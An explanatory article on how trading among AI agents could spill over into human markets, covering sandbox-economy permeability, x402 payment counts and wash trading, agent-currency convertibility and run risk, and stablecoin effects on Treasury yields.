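# How trading between AI agents affects human markets

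## What is an agent economy, and how can it affect markets outside it?

An agent economy is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that takes actions, including payments and trades, without a person approving each step. One agent might pay another to test a piece of code, buy a data set, or negotiate the price of a used bicycle on someone's behalf. The human economy consists of the other markets, where people and ordinary firms trade. No agent economy is wholly separate from the human economy, because someone has to pay for the computers agents run on, and agents work for people who want something from them. Economists and AI researchers have therefore begun to ask how trade between agents affects prices, incomes and output in the human economy. Direct measurements are scarce, and much of the reasoning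 relies on what economists know about countries, stock exchanges and digital tokens, which may not apply to agents.

### Agents and the people behind them

A small real example is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market in second-hand goods that the AI company ran among its staff in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees told Claude, the company's AI model, which belongings they would sell, what they would like to buy, and at what prices. Each then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system without going back to their owners for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them. Anthropic gave each person a gift card for $100 plus what their agent had earned, minus what it had spent.

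The employees in this market were the principals. A principal is the person or firm that an agent acts for and that bears the resulting gains and losses. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and he bore the cost. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare such mistakes to a familiar problem with contracts. Nobody can specify in advance what should happen in every situation, so an agent with incomplete instructions will sometimes make choices its principal would not have made. Anthropic was the operator, the party that runs an agent market and sets the rules about what may enter and leave it.

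A principal is not the same as a user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, so a coding agent's user may be another agent that has subcontracted part of a job to it. Work can be subcontracted many times, but the effect on the human economy depends on who gains or loses money at the end of the chain.

Definitions also differ over how much freedom a system needs to count as an agent. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, requires that the system can act without a human approving each step, as the definition above does. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, also includes software that does most tasks alone but turns to its principal for critical decisions. Spending money is often one of those decisions. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a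 note for the International Monetary Fund, reports that humans typically still review and finalise the purchases that agents line up, and that adoption in payments is early and limited. Under the stricter definition, a shopping assistant that asks before it pays is a tool inside the human economy. It becomes a participant in an agent economy when it pays without asking and trades with another agent.

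### The boundary, and who controls it

The terms usually used to describe the boundary between the agent and human economies come from *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. They call an agent economy a "sandbox economy", after the enclosed environments in which programmers test software, and they classify such economies along two dimensions.

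Agent economies differ in their origin and in the permeability of their boundary with the human economy. An agent economy is intentional if somebody builds it for a purpose, such as a safe experiment, and emergent if it arises as a by-product of many people and firms adopting agents. The boundary is the set of rules and technical limits on what may pass between the two economies, and permeability is the extent to which events on one side influence the other. This influence runs in both directions. For example, a rise in the price of electricity can disrupt an agent market, and a collapse among agents can hurt people.

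The two dimensions vary independently, which gives four combinations. Tomašev and colleagues expect an emergent and highly permeable economy unless somebody changes course. At the extreme, this is hardly a separate economy, only agents taking part in the existing one. Intentional and sealed economies are easiest to find in research. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) follows 100 simulated agents through thousands of rounds of decisions, with a ledger that conserves money in every transaction, so none enters or leaves. Early proposals for agent sandboxes were intentional but permeable, and so was the Anthropic market. The remaining combination is a boundary that nobody planned. Some separation could arise this way if people and AI systems find it awkward to do business with one another.

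The Anthropic experiment shows how much the boundary matters. The company ran its market four times in parallel, with the same people and goods, but honoured the deals from only one run. One of the other three runs used the same AI model for every agent, as the real run did. Its agents negotiated in the same way, but no goods changed hands because the company had chosen not to honour their deals.

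Sealed agent markets can be useful for research. Tomašev and colleagues recognise them as a way to experiment safely, and Anthropic learned how different models bargain from the runs it did not honour. The same paper also says that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", since agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, who use ordinary money. That is too strong as a general claim, but it holds for a market meant to make money, because nobody will pay for software that can never leave the place where agents wrote it.

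*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from December of the same year, puts the point more carefully as the "leakage problem". An agent market is economically valuable because it can affect the real world, but every opening that lets value out can also let harm out. The paper therefore proposes a permeable market in which the operator defines, monitors and controls every input and output. Agents would fetch outside data through vetted gateways, and a human would check consequential outputs. Before any agent could enter, including one created by another agent, the operator would have to tie it to its owner's verified legal identity. The paper concedes that the human check may fail at the volumes agents can produce. Nobody has yet tried the whole arrangement on a working market of any size.

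Another difficulty is that no operator sets permeability alone. Tomašev and colleagues describe it as a collective property that results from human choices. They do not explain the mechanism at length, but a hypothetical case shows how it could work. Suppose an operator forbids participants to exchange the market's internal money for dollars. Two principals can still agree that one will transfer internal money to the other, who will wire dollars back through a bank. A rival operator can also open a market that allows exchange, and principals who want their earnings in dollars will move there. Each person acts sensibly, but together they make the boundary much more permeable than the first operator intended, and perhaps more permeable than any of them would have wanted.

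This partly conflicts with the same paper's description of permeability as "the critical and controllable design variable". Both statements can be true only if somebody can bind all the operators at once, through regulation or an agreement that holds. The paper describes such coordination as hard, and gives that as a reason to expect the permeable outcome by default. It adds that permeability also depends on how much of all economic activity goes through agent markets. An enormous agent market with strict rules may therefore affect outside markets more than a tiny one with no rules.

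### Six channels

A channel is a route by which activity in the agent economy changes prices, incomes or output in the human economy. Six of them cover most of what researchers worry about or hope for:

1. Conversion. Holders exchange an agent currency, a unit of account meant for use among agents and distinct from national money, for dollars or euros. If many want to leave at once, whoever promised them dollars has to find the dollars somewhere.
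2. Arbitrage. Traders buy a thing where it is cheap and sell it, or its equivalent, where it is dear. If agents charge less for a service than human firms do, arbitrage pulls the two prices towards each other.
3. Information in prices. People outside see what agents pay for something and revise their own bids, quotes or forecasts.
4. Shared inputs. Agents need electricity and compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips in data centres) on which AI models run. So do many other buyers.
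5. Principals' wealth. The gains and losses from agents' trades land on people and firms, who then spend, borrow, invest or hire differently.
6. Competing output. Agents produce code, reports and services that compete with what humans sell.

Conversion, arbitrage and competing output can affect outside markets only if a payment or delivery passes between someone inside the agent economy and someone outside it.

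The other three need no such transaction. A consultant can read a price list without buying from it. Agents in a perfectly sealed simulation still occupy chips that another customer might have rented, and the researchers still pay the data centre for them. A principal whose agent has made gains on paper may book a more expensive holiday out of savings held elsewhere, before taking any money out of the market. Wealth is partly a mixed case, though, because the principal must convert the gain before spending it. An operator that monitors only transactions between its market and the outside will therefore miss many of these effects.

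In the Anthropic market, agents' bargains changed what real people owned and how much they had to spend. This is direct evidence for the wealth channel, though only for sums about the size of a gift card. The support for most of the list is more indirect. Tomašev and colleagues call the displacement of human jobs perhaps the most significant challenge of a permeable agent economy, but the research they cite for it concerns earlier waves of automation and AI in general. Hadfield and Koh argue from theory that agents buying on people's behalf will make mistakes, and that these will cancel out only if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent. If many agents err in the same direction, prices can stop reflecting what people want, and anyone who relies on those prices for information will be misled.

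The closest official precedent concerns crypto-assets, digital tokens that also trade in their own markets alongside the ordinary financial system. *Assessment of Risks to Financial Stability from Crypto-assets* (2022), published by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, names four routes by which trouble in those markets might spread: the exposures of banks and funds, changes in investors' wealth, loss of confidence, and use in payments. Exposures and wealth correspond roughly to the wealth channel above, payments to conversion, and confidence to information, since a scare can spread among people who own no tokens. Competing output has no counterpart on that list because tokens don't do work such as writing software.

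Crypto-assets had reached a value of $2.6 trillion, around 1% of global financial assets, but the FSB found that, as of February 2022, their price swings had not spilled over into wider financial markets. It also warned that links to large institutions were growing quickly and that gaps in the data made the risk hard to judge. Its assessment covered financial stability, not the broader effects on prices and incomes. For example, an agent market could halve the rates that freelance programmers charge without harming any bank.

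### An example market

Some arguments about these channels are hard to follow without numbers. The market described next is invented to work through the arithmetic, and it is not evidence for those arguments.

An operator runs a market in which agents trade in credits, an agent currency. There are 1 billion credits outstanding, worth $10 million at the official rate of 100 credits to the dollar. The operator holds $4 million in reserves to back them, or 40 cents for each dollar's worth of credits. Two hundred principals have agents in the market, and they hold an average of 5 million credits each, officially worth $50,000. The agents buy compute and sell software work outside the market. All dollars entering or leaving the market pass through the operator's exchange window.

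Trade between AI agents is plausible. *Diagon* (2026) is a testbed in which agents buy and sell coding, analysis and similar work from each other. Any agent can post tasks or take them on, but the agents gradually specialised in one role and formed reciprocal trading relationships, although nobody had assigned them roles.

Suppose a company outside the example market orders a program for $1,000 and pays at the window. The operator adds the $1,000 to its reserves and issues 100,000 new credits to the agent that takes the job. That agent pays a second agent 30,000 credits for testing. Payments between agents only move credits from one account to another; the reserves change only when dollars come in or go out. The first agent also needs $600 of compute, so it returns 60,000 credits to the window, and the operator cancels them and pays the data centre $600. At the end, the reserves have risen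 by $400 and the credits outstanding by 40,000, of which the first agent holds 10,000 and the tester 30,000.

At $10 million, the example market is far too small to move the price of compute or software anywhere, so its ratios are more instructive than its size. But it does show the difference between the two groups of channels. If the operator shut the window, no one could cash in credits, no outside customer could pay for a program, and a trader who had spotted a price gap would have no official way to profit from it. But a software firm could still look up what agents charge for a code review and lower its own quote. The agents would still need computers, and someone would have to pay for them with other money if the market were to continue. A principal with $50,000 in credits that she could no longer withdraw might well put off replacing her car.

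## How much do AI agents pay one another today?

The best public evidence on agents' spending comes from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web resource as part of requesting it. Coinbase, an American crypto exchange, introduced it in May 2025. Nearly all the money moves in USDC, a stablecoin, which is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value (here one dollar) and backs with reserves. The transfers appear on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. Software has made well over 100 million x402 payments, but they total only tens of millions of dollars, and by one careful estimate, less than $2 million of that looks like purchases by agents.

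### How an x402 payment works

Suppose an agent needs the text of a web page. Firecrawl, a company that fetches web pages for other people's software, sells this for one cent per query, according to Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. The purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent asks the seller's server for the page.
2. The server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", which had lain dormant in the web's basic protocol, and adds a price and an address to pay.
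3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount of USDC and repeats its request.
4. A third party called a facilitator checks the authorisation, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The seller delivers the page.

A developer first puts stablecoins in the agent's wallet (its account on the blockchain), and the agent spends them as it works, without anyone approving each purchase. Cards work poorly for these purchases because the processing fee can exceed the price.

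The blockchain records which wallet paid, which wallet received the money, how much and when. It doesn't record the request or the 402 reply, which pass directly between two computers. As *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains, an x402 payment therefore looks the same on the ledger as any other USDC transfer of the same signed type, so counting these transfers gives only an upper bound on x402 payments. The true figure can be much lower. In *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), the data company Bitquery counted every transfer of this type on five blockchains in August 2026 and found that 88% of the $2.59 billion went through a single contract that people use to move USDC between blockchains.

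Even when a payment is known to have used x402, the ledger doesn't show what kind of software sent it. A ten-line script that buys a weather forecast every hour signs the same authorisation as an agent that decided it needed one. The ledger also doesn't show who controls a wallet, so a payment between two wallets controlled by the same person looks like a sale.

### The headline counts

Chainalysis, which sells blockchain analysis, counted more than 138 million x402 payments by the third quarter of 2026 on Base, the blockchain that Coinbase started. The figure in mid-2025 was about 1,500. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that more than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. In *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report by the crypto trading firm Keyrock, Harvey writes that agents have settled over $73 million across 176 million transactions.

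Both firms do business in the field they are measuring. Keyrock also worked on its report with three companies that have a stake in the field: Coinbase, which built x402; Tempo, which built a competing protocol with the payments company Stripe; and Virtuals, which runs a facilitator. These interests don't make the counts false, but Harvey attributes the whole sum to agents, which the ledger cannot support. Some data suppliers build the same assumption into their products. Dune's *agentic payments*, the documentation for one widely available data set, classifies the payments as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence.

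Levine gives three very different totals for the same 30 days. The x402 project's own website reported $24 million, a figure the news agency Bloomberg repeated. Transfers on the blockchain came to about $3 million. An analyst at the data firm Artemis then removed wallets that traded with themselves or passed money in circles, which left $1.6 million. Levine is a partner at a16z crypto, which invests in the industry, so he had little reason to prefer the lowest number. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026), an Argentine news report from October, still gives $24 million in 30 days.

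### How much of the money reaches someone else?

In the most thorough study of who is paying whom, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (July 2026), Ling, Zhou and colleagues examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base over 280 days, from September 2025 to June 2026. They counted a USDC transfer only if it carried the mark of a signed authorisation and came through one of 30 known facilitators. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million in total, an average of about 32 cents each.

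They then examined the transfers around each payment to see who had funded the paying wallet and where the recipient sent the money. They grouped wallets that shared a distinctive source of funds or had improbably similar addresses. They call a payment fictitious if a wallet pays itself or if the money circulates in a group that pays nothing to anyone outside it. They call it internal if the payer and recipient belong to the same group but some money does leave the group. The remaining payments are unattributed, because the recipient is not in any group they could link to the payer.

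| Type of payment | Share of number | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

Most payments are internal, but most of the money moves in fictitious payments, and nearly all of that money is sent by wallets to themselves. Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of one another. In a typical case of internal payments, someone put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet it had originally come from.

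Trading with oneself to make a market look busier is called wash trading. It could be rewarding here because public league tables rank x402 services by number of payments, and promoters of some crypto tokens cite the same numbers. It is also cheap, because the facilitator pays the network fee and the person sending money in circles pays almost nothing. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments cost the facilitators about $356,000 in fees. When Coinbase, which runs the largest facilitator, began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, the daily number of payments fell by nearly 700,000. Some of the big groups were shutting down in the same weeks, though, so the fee may not explain the whole drop. Ling and colleagues make no claim about anyone's intentions.

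Ling and colleagues estimate that between $187,861 and about $20.3 million of the $44.1 million was independent trade. The upper figure is everything they could not prove fictitious. It includes the internal payments, because a company that holds money for its customers' agents might also fill many wallets from one account, and the transfers might reflect real purchases. Without those payments, the upper figure is $12.8 million. The lower figure is the unattributed money that reached a seller listed in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 services.

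The lower figure of $187,861 may include payments that aren't genuine. As the paper acknowledges, a listed seller could be buying from itself through a wallet that the method failed to link. The true amount could also be far higher, since private services don't appear in the catalogue. A statistical model in the same paper flags 88% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured traffic, but that result deserves little weight. The researchers trained the model on wallets that people had labelled by their behaviour, and real agents also make tiny, regular, identical payments.

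Chainalysis's running total can only rise, so it doesn't show that 107 million of the payments Ling and colleagues counted were made in November and December 2025, or that the number of paying wallets fell from about 175,000 in October to 15,000 in January. Chainalysis also found that around 90% of active wallets received more money within 30 days, up from about 71% a year earlier, and took this as a sign of continuing use. But the calculation covers only wallets that paid on at least two different days, according to *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, a Turkish report on the findings. Ling and colleagues found that wallets in the fictitious and internal groups were the most persistent. About 2% of them were active on only one day, compared with 73% of all payers. Someone running a wash-trading scheme would need to fund a wallet repeatedly, just as a real customer would.

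Some people do seem to be running small, steady businesses on x402, although the median seller in August collected only $2.50. Payers of the listed services tend to be busy at particular hours, which suggests that people are setting them to work, whereas the fictitious traffic is nearly constant throughout the day. Bitquery found that fewer than 6% of the wallets that received a payment on Base in July received another in August, but about three quarters of the roughly 1,300 that received ten or more in July were still trading.

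### How much of it comes from agents?

A payment to an independent seller may still come from an ordinary script rather than an AI agent. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-monitoring company TRM Labs, tries to estimate the agents' share of payments on three blockchains, Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 to September 2026. It starts from 198.9 million payments totaling $52.7 million. Hodge excluded wallets paying themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers, which left $25.6 million, about half the money.

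He then applied two tests to the payers. A wallet passes the permissive test if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in amount. To pass the strict test, it must also have shown this pattern for months, and either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller. Payments from wallets that passed made up between 0.6% and 7.5% of the $25.6 million, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over the whole period. Hodge estimates that these payments now total about $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

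The weak point is the requirement that amounts vary. Hodge assumes that an agent will shop around while a script buys the same thing repeatedly, and he acknowledges that this may exclude real agents with a single purpose. An agent that uses x402 only to buy pages from Firecrawl would pay one cent every time and fail both tests. Varied prices are also weak evidence that a buyer is an agent. Bitquery found one wallet on Base that made 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days, at 183,820 different prices. Hodge's screen for bulk flows should catch that wallet, but a smaller one with the same payment pattern might get through. TRM Labs sells monitoring, and the article ends by calling for "agentic compliance", but the company would presumably gain more from a large estimate than from a small one.

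Bitquery's own monthly figure is higher because it counts very small payments as agents' payments. Bitquery says agents on Base and Polygon moved about $57,000 in August, but its own data suggests that this is too low. One set of wallets on Polygon, passing a cent at a time among themselves, accounts for the entire $57,000, and the busy wallet on Base must have added about as much again. These two loops made up 83% of the payments that Bitquery attributed to agents, so a more accurate total would still mostly measure them.

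The two main studies both discard about half the money and arrive at a low figure of between $150,000 and $190,000, but these similar results do not confirm each other because the studies measure different things. Ling and colleagues test whether the money reached an independent party, while Hodge tests whether the payer behaved like an agent. A script buying real data could pass the first test and fail the second. Together, the studies support the conclusion that the headline totals cannot be read as agents' spending.

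Neither study measures what agents pay one another. Firecrawl is a company, so an agent that buys its tool is trading with the human economy. Ling and colleagues found that money on Base flows almost entirely one way, from many payers to a few recipients, unlike the reciprocal trade in the *Diagon* testbed. An ordinary business with many customers would produce the same pattern, so it isn't evidence of fraud. An agent might also sell from one wallet and buy from another, which would hide two-way trade. Still, the pattern gives little reason to think there is much two-way trade between agents on x402. If Hodge's range for agents as payers is about right, trade between agents is some fraction of it, and too small to affect prices elsewhere.

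### Payments that these counts leave out

Agents can also pay by card. BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* reports that Circle, which issues USDC, told Chainalysis that card networks serve purchases started by consumers, while stablecoins serve payments between machines. A flight costs thousands of times as much as a web query, so a modest number of card purchases could add up to more than all payments on x402. As Davidovic and Tourpe noted, though, people usually still approve such purchases, so many would not count as agents' payments. Sellers such as Firecrawl also accept cards, and an agent working through its developer's paid account would leave no public record.

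Only partial data exist for other blockchains and protocols. *x402-Zahlungen* (Adrian, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 the dashboard of t54, a payments company, showed nearly 12 million x402 transactions on the XRP Ledger, which neither of the main studies covers. On Base, Ling and colleagues linked t54 to a group of wallets that made 29.5 million payments, fewer than 1% of which went outside the group, so the XRP Ledger total also needs to be checked for payments within a single group. Visa's *agentic payments from the ground up* reports that the protocol that Tempo and Stripe built, with contributions from Visa, settled only about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

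Credits inside a company's own system are harder to see. In the example market, a payment between two agents would appear only in the operator's database. The x402 counts exclude Anthropic's office market, where trade came to about $4,000 in one week, not far below $5,000, the low end of Hodge's range for a month of x402. The total amount of such trade inside companies is unknown because only the companies could count it.

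Trading accounts may be the largest omission from the counts above. iProUP reports that agents have begun to trade on crypto markets, and *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), an academic survey, describes agents carrying out long sequences of financial transactions on blockchains. These trades do not need x402, so the counts would miss them. They could also involve much larger sums. A single $2 million token purchase by an agent would exceed the top of Hodge's range for sixteen months of payments.

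## What happens when agents' money can be exchanged for dollars?

Agents that pay through x402 mostly hold USDC, which trades for dollars at any hour. An operator that issues its own agent currency has to decide whether to offer convertibility, the right to exchange that currency for national money. The operator can grant this right in both directions, in one, or in neither. The choice affects what outside customers can buy, how much principals can lose, and whether the operator can run out of dollars.

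### Four regimes

| Regime | What passes through the operator's window | Can holders claim more dollars than the operator has? |
|---|---|---|
| No conversion | Nothing | No |
| Paying in only | Dollars from principals and customers to the operator | No |
| Paying out only | Dollars from the operator to principals | Yes |
| Both ways | Dollars in either direction | Yes, unless reserves cover every claim and the operator can sell them in time |

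When agents' money can't be exchanged for dollars, as in the simulated town, agents can get rich or go broke without any dollars changing hands. Their trading can then affect human markets only through channels that don't require payments between the two economies.

If principals can pay dollars in but can't take them out, credits work like tokens at an amusement arcade. Principals buy credits, their agents spend them, and the operator keeps the dollars. A principal can't lose more than she paid in, and the operator never owes anyone dollars. But an agent that earns credits can't turn them into anything its principal wants, so she will probably look for a newcomer to sell them to. The newcomer would rather pay her 80 cents for a credit than pay the operator a dollar, so principals can then exchange credits for dollars unofficially.

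The Anthropic office market paid money out to participants but took none in. Trades only moved the agents' starting budgets among the 69 participants, so the gift cards would cost the company $6,900 in total however the agents traded. If an operator ran the same kind of market but kept issuing credits as rewards, the amount it owed would have no such cap, and it would have no dollars coming in to cover the payouts.

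The example market converts both ways, so principals can take their gains home as well as pay in.

Evidence from countries suggests that people can get around limits on conversion. *Dollarisation and monetary control*, a study from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), compared foreign-currency bank deposits with inflows into dollar stablecoins in more than 130 economies. The stablecoin flows barely responded to capital controls, partly because some tokens circulate beyond regulators' reach, according to a Turkish news report, *BIS: Stablecoinler sermaye kontrollerini zayıflatabilir*. The study also found that such use of dollars is hard to reverse once people have adopted it. An operator has more control than a government because its credits exist only in its own database and it can block a transfer. But it can't see a bank payment that two principals arrange privately, and it doesn't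 control conversion if its agents trade in USDC.

### From an agent's sale to the Treasury market

Suppose a trading agent wants to turn $1 million of USDC into dollars.

1. The agent sells the tokens on a crypto exchange. It usually can't go to Circle, the issuer, because only a few large firms redeem stablecoins directly, as Qadi, Gong and Medda explain in *Stablecoin Runs as Safe-Asset Stress Signals* (2026).
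2. If somebody else wants USDC, the tokens change hands and nothing more happens. If sellers outnumber buyers, the price slips, and a trading firm buys the tokens at perhaps 99.9 cents.
3. The trading firm presents them to Circle, which pays a dollar for each and cancels them.
4. Circle finds the dollars by using cash or selling reserves. It reports holding $63 billion in US Treasury securities and in short loans secured on government debt, according to PYMNTS's *Stablecoin Slowdown Could Hinder Government Plans to Sell Debt* (2026).
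5. If Circle sells Treasury bills, their price falls a little and their yield rises.

A Treasury bill is a loan to the US government for a year or less. The buyer pays less than the government will repay, so a lower price means a higher yield. Bill yields usually move by a few basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A rise of one basis point lowers the value of $1 million of three-month bills by about $25. So an issuer that had to sell $1 billion of these bills after yields rose by eight basis points would lose only about $200,000. Such a rise matters more to the government, which has to keep borrowing, and to anyone whose interest rate follows the bill rate. The issuer is in much more danger if some of its reserves are missing or inaccessible.

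### Why a promise to pay in full can cause a run

The operator of the example market owes $10 million and has $4 million. On an ordinary day this is enough, because few principals cash out. Suppose a rumour about the operator's accounts leads principals to expect a rush, and all 200 try to cash out. The operator pays $50,000 to each in order of arrival, so the first 80 are paid in full and the other 120 get nothing. Each withdrawal leaves less money for each dollar still owed. The operator has 40 cents per dollar owed at the start, 25 cents after 40 principals have cashed out, and 14 cents after 60.

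A principal has no reason to withdraw her money if she expects everyone else to leave theirs in. If she expects a rush, she should try to withdraw before the others, and so should any agent instructed to protect her money. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. People race because the operator promises to pay each withdrawal in full. If it instead divided its reserves equally, everyone would get $20,000 no matter when they withdrew, and nobody would gain by being early, although the $6 million would still be missing.

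A run can also bankrupt an operator that has enough assets but can't sell them quickly at full value. Suppose the operator held the full $10 million, but $6 million of it was in data-centre loans that would sell today for only 80 cents on the dollar. Selling the loans in a rush would leave it with $8.8 million, enough to pay 176 principals. The last 24 would get nothing, although all 200 would have been paid if they had waited for the loans to mature.

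This reasoning applies the theory of bank runs, which Qadi and colleagues trace to a 1983 model by Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, to an invented market. Stablecoins are closer to agent currencies than banks are. In some ways they are also more exposed to runs than banks, because they trade around the clock and have neither deposit insurance nor a central bank that will lend to them in an emergency.

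### USDC in March 2023

USDC had a run in March 2023. Circle disclosed that $3.3 billion of its reserves were at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed, and USDC fell as low as 87 cents. Anyone who bought at that price and later redeemed for a dollar would make 15%, so buyers must have seriously doubted whether or when Circle would pay. Qadi and colleagues estimate that holders redeemed about $5 billion between 11 and 15 March, including $1.65 billion on the worst day. Some money moved into Tether's USDT, the largest stablecoin.

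The price was back above 99.9 cents by 14 March, after the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits. Holders still redeemed another $1.14 billion the next day.

The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, sets reserve requirements for stablecoin issuers. It takes effect on 18 January 2027, as does an October 2026 rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, for the issuers it oversees. According to MPost's *White House Economic Advisers Release Study On Stablecoin Yield*, the law allows issuers to hold reserves only in cash, bank deposits, short-term Treasuries, loans secured on Treasuries and certain money market funds. Under the OCC rule, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*, reserves must always be worth at least as much as the tokens. The rule also requires issuers to keep 5% of reserves immediately available,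 put no more than 40% with one counterparty (with some exceptions), and generally redeem tokens within two business days.

The OCC had proposed a stricter 10% requirement for immediate liquidity, according to Sheppard's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). It also dropped a plan to give issuers seven extra days automatically when redemption requests passed 10% of a stablecoin's value within 24 hours. Commenters had argued that the delay could add to the stress, presumably because holders would rush to redeem before it began. Issuers must now notify the OCC when requests pass that threshold and ask if they want more time. Other agencies' rules for the issuers they supervise are mostly still proposals, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026).

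There was about $72 billion of USDC in mid-2026. Five percent of that is $3.6 billion, about twice the redemptions on the worst day of March 2023. The 40% limit on counterparties looks much looser, because it would be almost $29 billion, nearly nine times what Circle had at Silicon Valley Bank.

The rule also relies on issuers being able to sell Treasury bills during a panic. Srinivasan and Wang (2026), in *Are payment stablecoins too risky to be used for payments?*, argue that issuers would probably struggle to do so because many other holders would be selling too. The article appeared in the American Bankers Association's journal, and banks compete with stablecoins for deposits, but this conflict of interest doesn't invalidate the argument.

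The GENIUS Act could also apply to agent currencies. Mayer Brown explains that it covers digital assets meant for payment if their issuer must redeem them for a fixed amount of money and leads people to expect a stable value. If the credits in the example market count as digital assets, their operator would break the law by holding only $4 million. An operator that accepted dollars for credits but never paid dollars back would have no duty to redeem them, so its credits would seem to fall outside the definition.

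### What stablecoin flows do to Treasury yields

No study has isolated the effect of agents' money on Treasury yields, but several estimates exist for stablecoins as a whole. *Stablecoins and safe asset prices* (Ahmed and Aldasoro, 2025), a BIS working paper revised in February 2026, uses daily data on six dollar stablecoins from January 2021 to March 2025. A simple comparison of yields and stablecoin flows is misleading because each can affect the other and other events can move both. Such a comparison gives an effect about as large as a quarter-point interest rate cut by the Federal Reserve.

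To get around this, Ahmed and Aldasoro took the daily movements of a crypto price index and removed whatever they could predict using shares, yields, gold, oil, the dollar and similar indicators. This left booms and busts specific to crypto, which draw money into or out of stablecoins but have no other obvious way to affect Treasury bills. They then estimated how bill yields responded to the stablecoin flows explained by these shocks, while allowing for changes in neighbouring yields, bill auctions and money market funds.

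Ahmed and Aldasoro found that an unusually large inflow of $3.5 billion over five days lowers the three-month yield by 2.5 to 3.5 basis points. The effect is 5 to 8 basis points when bills are scarce and statistically indistinguishable from zero when the government has issued plenty of them. They cite research in which $100 billion of Federal Reserve purchases lowered long-term yields by only 5 to 15 basis points, so their estimate implies roughly ten times as much movement per dollar, although for a different kind of debt.

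The evidence on outflows is weaker. In 2025 versions of their paper, Ahmed and Aldasoro estimated that outflows of $3.5 billion raise yields by about 6 to 8 basis points, two to three times as much as inflows of the same size lower them. The result was borderline statistically significant. In the main text of the 2026 revision, they no longer give a separate estimate and say only that outflows may have a larger effect under stress.

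A newer BIS study, with data to March 2026, found that a $3.5 billion inflow into stablecoins lowers the Treasury yield by almost 4 basis points within ten days. The effect disappears after about a month, according to CNA's *Stablecoin demand bolsters dollar, lowers Treasury yields, BIS study shows*, a December news report. The same inflow raised the dollar by around 0.3% against other currencies. *Stablecoin flows and spillovers to FX markets* (2026) reports that more than 70% of conversions from national money into stablecoins are from currencies other than the dollar, so a principal in Istanbul who funds an agent with USDC is also selling lira.

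In November 2026, Qadi and colleagues found no relationship on the average day. They counted tokens instead of using market value, which can rise as a token's price recovers even while people are still cashing out. This difference in method probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Ahmed and Aldasoro got slightly stronger results when they used records of tokens created and destroyed.

Qadi and colleagues found that Treasury yields fell during crypto panics, whereas sales of stablecoin reserves would have raised them. They examined the collapse of the stablecoin TerraUSD in May 2022, the failure of the crypto exchange FTX that November, and the USDC run. For each $1 billion that holders redeemed over five days, the three-month yield fell by 8.5 basis points within ten trading days. They suggest that frightened investors were buying far more government debt than stablecoin issuers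 were selling. Five-day redemptions never exceeded $3.4 billion in their data, whereas more than $900 billion of Treasuries changed hands every day by 2024.

The effect vanishes when Qadi and colleagues leave out the TerraUSD episode. The result also doesn't rule out some pressure from reserve sales. Across all the episodes they studied, three-month yields fell by less than two-year yields. They count this against reserve selling, but the same thing could happen if issuers' sales held bill yields up while fear pushed all yields down. A large inflow probably lowers bill yields by a few basis points for a few weeks, but it's unclear whether a large outflow raises or lowers them.

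### How large would agents' balances have to be?

Keyrock's $73 million total for agents' payments covers the year to April 2026, according to ForkLog's *Keyrock Identifies Cryptocurrencies as Financial Base for AI Agents*. The total is probably far too high, but it equals only about 0.1% of the USDC in circulation. Even this share exaggerates agents' weight, because agents can spend the same token many times in a year. Their effect on reserves depends on how much they hold, and nobody has published that figure. If principals topped up their agents' wallets once a month and the agents spent the money evenly, agents spending $73 million a year would hold about $3 million on average. On Hodge's higher estimate of $11,000 a month, they would hold about $5,500.

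Agents could produce a $3.5 billion outflow only if they held at least that much and withdrew it within a week. That sum is more than 1,000 times the $3 million and more than 600,000 times the $5,500. If they withdrew only a tenth of their money in a week, they would need to hold $35 billion, nearly half of all USDC in circulation. USDC in circulation fell by roughly $3 billion in the first half of 2026 as crypto trading slowed, a drop about 40 times Keyrock's figure for a year of agents' payments.

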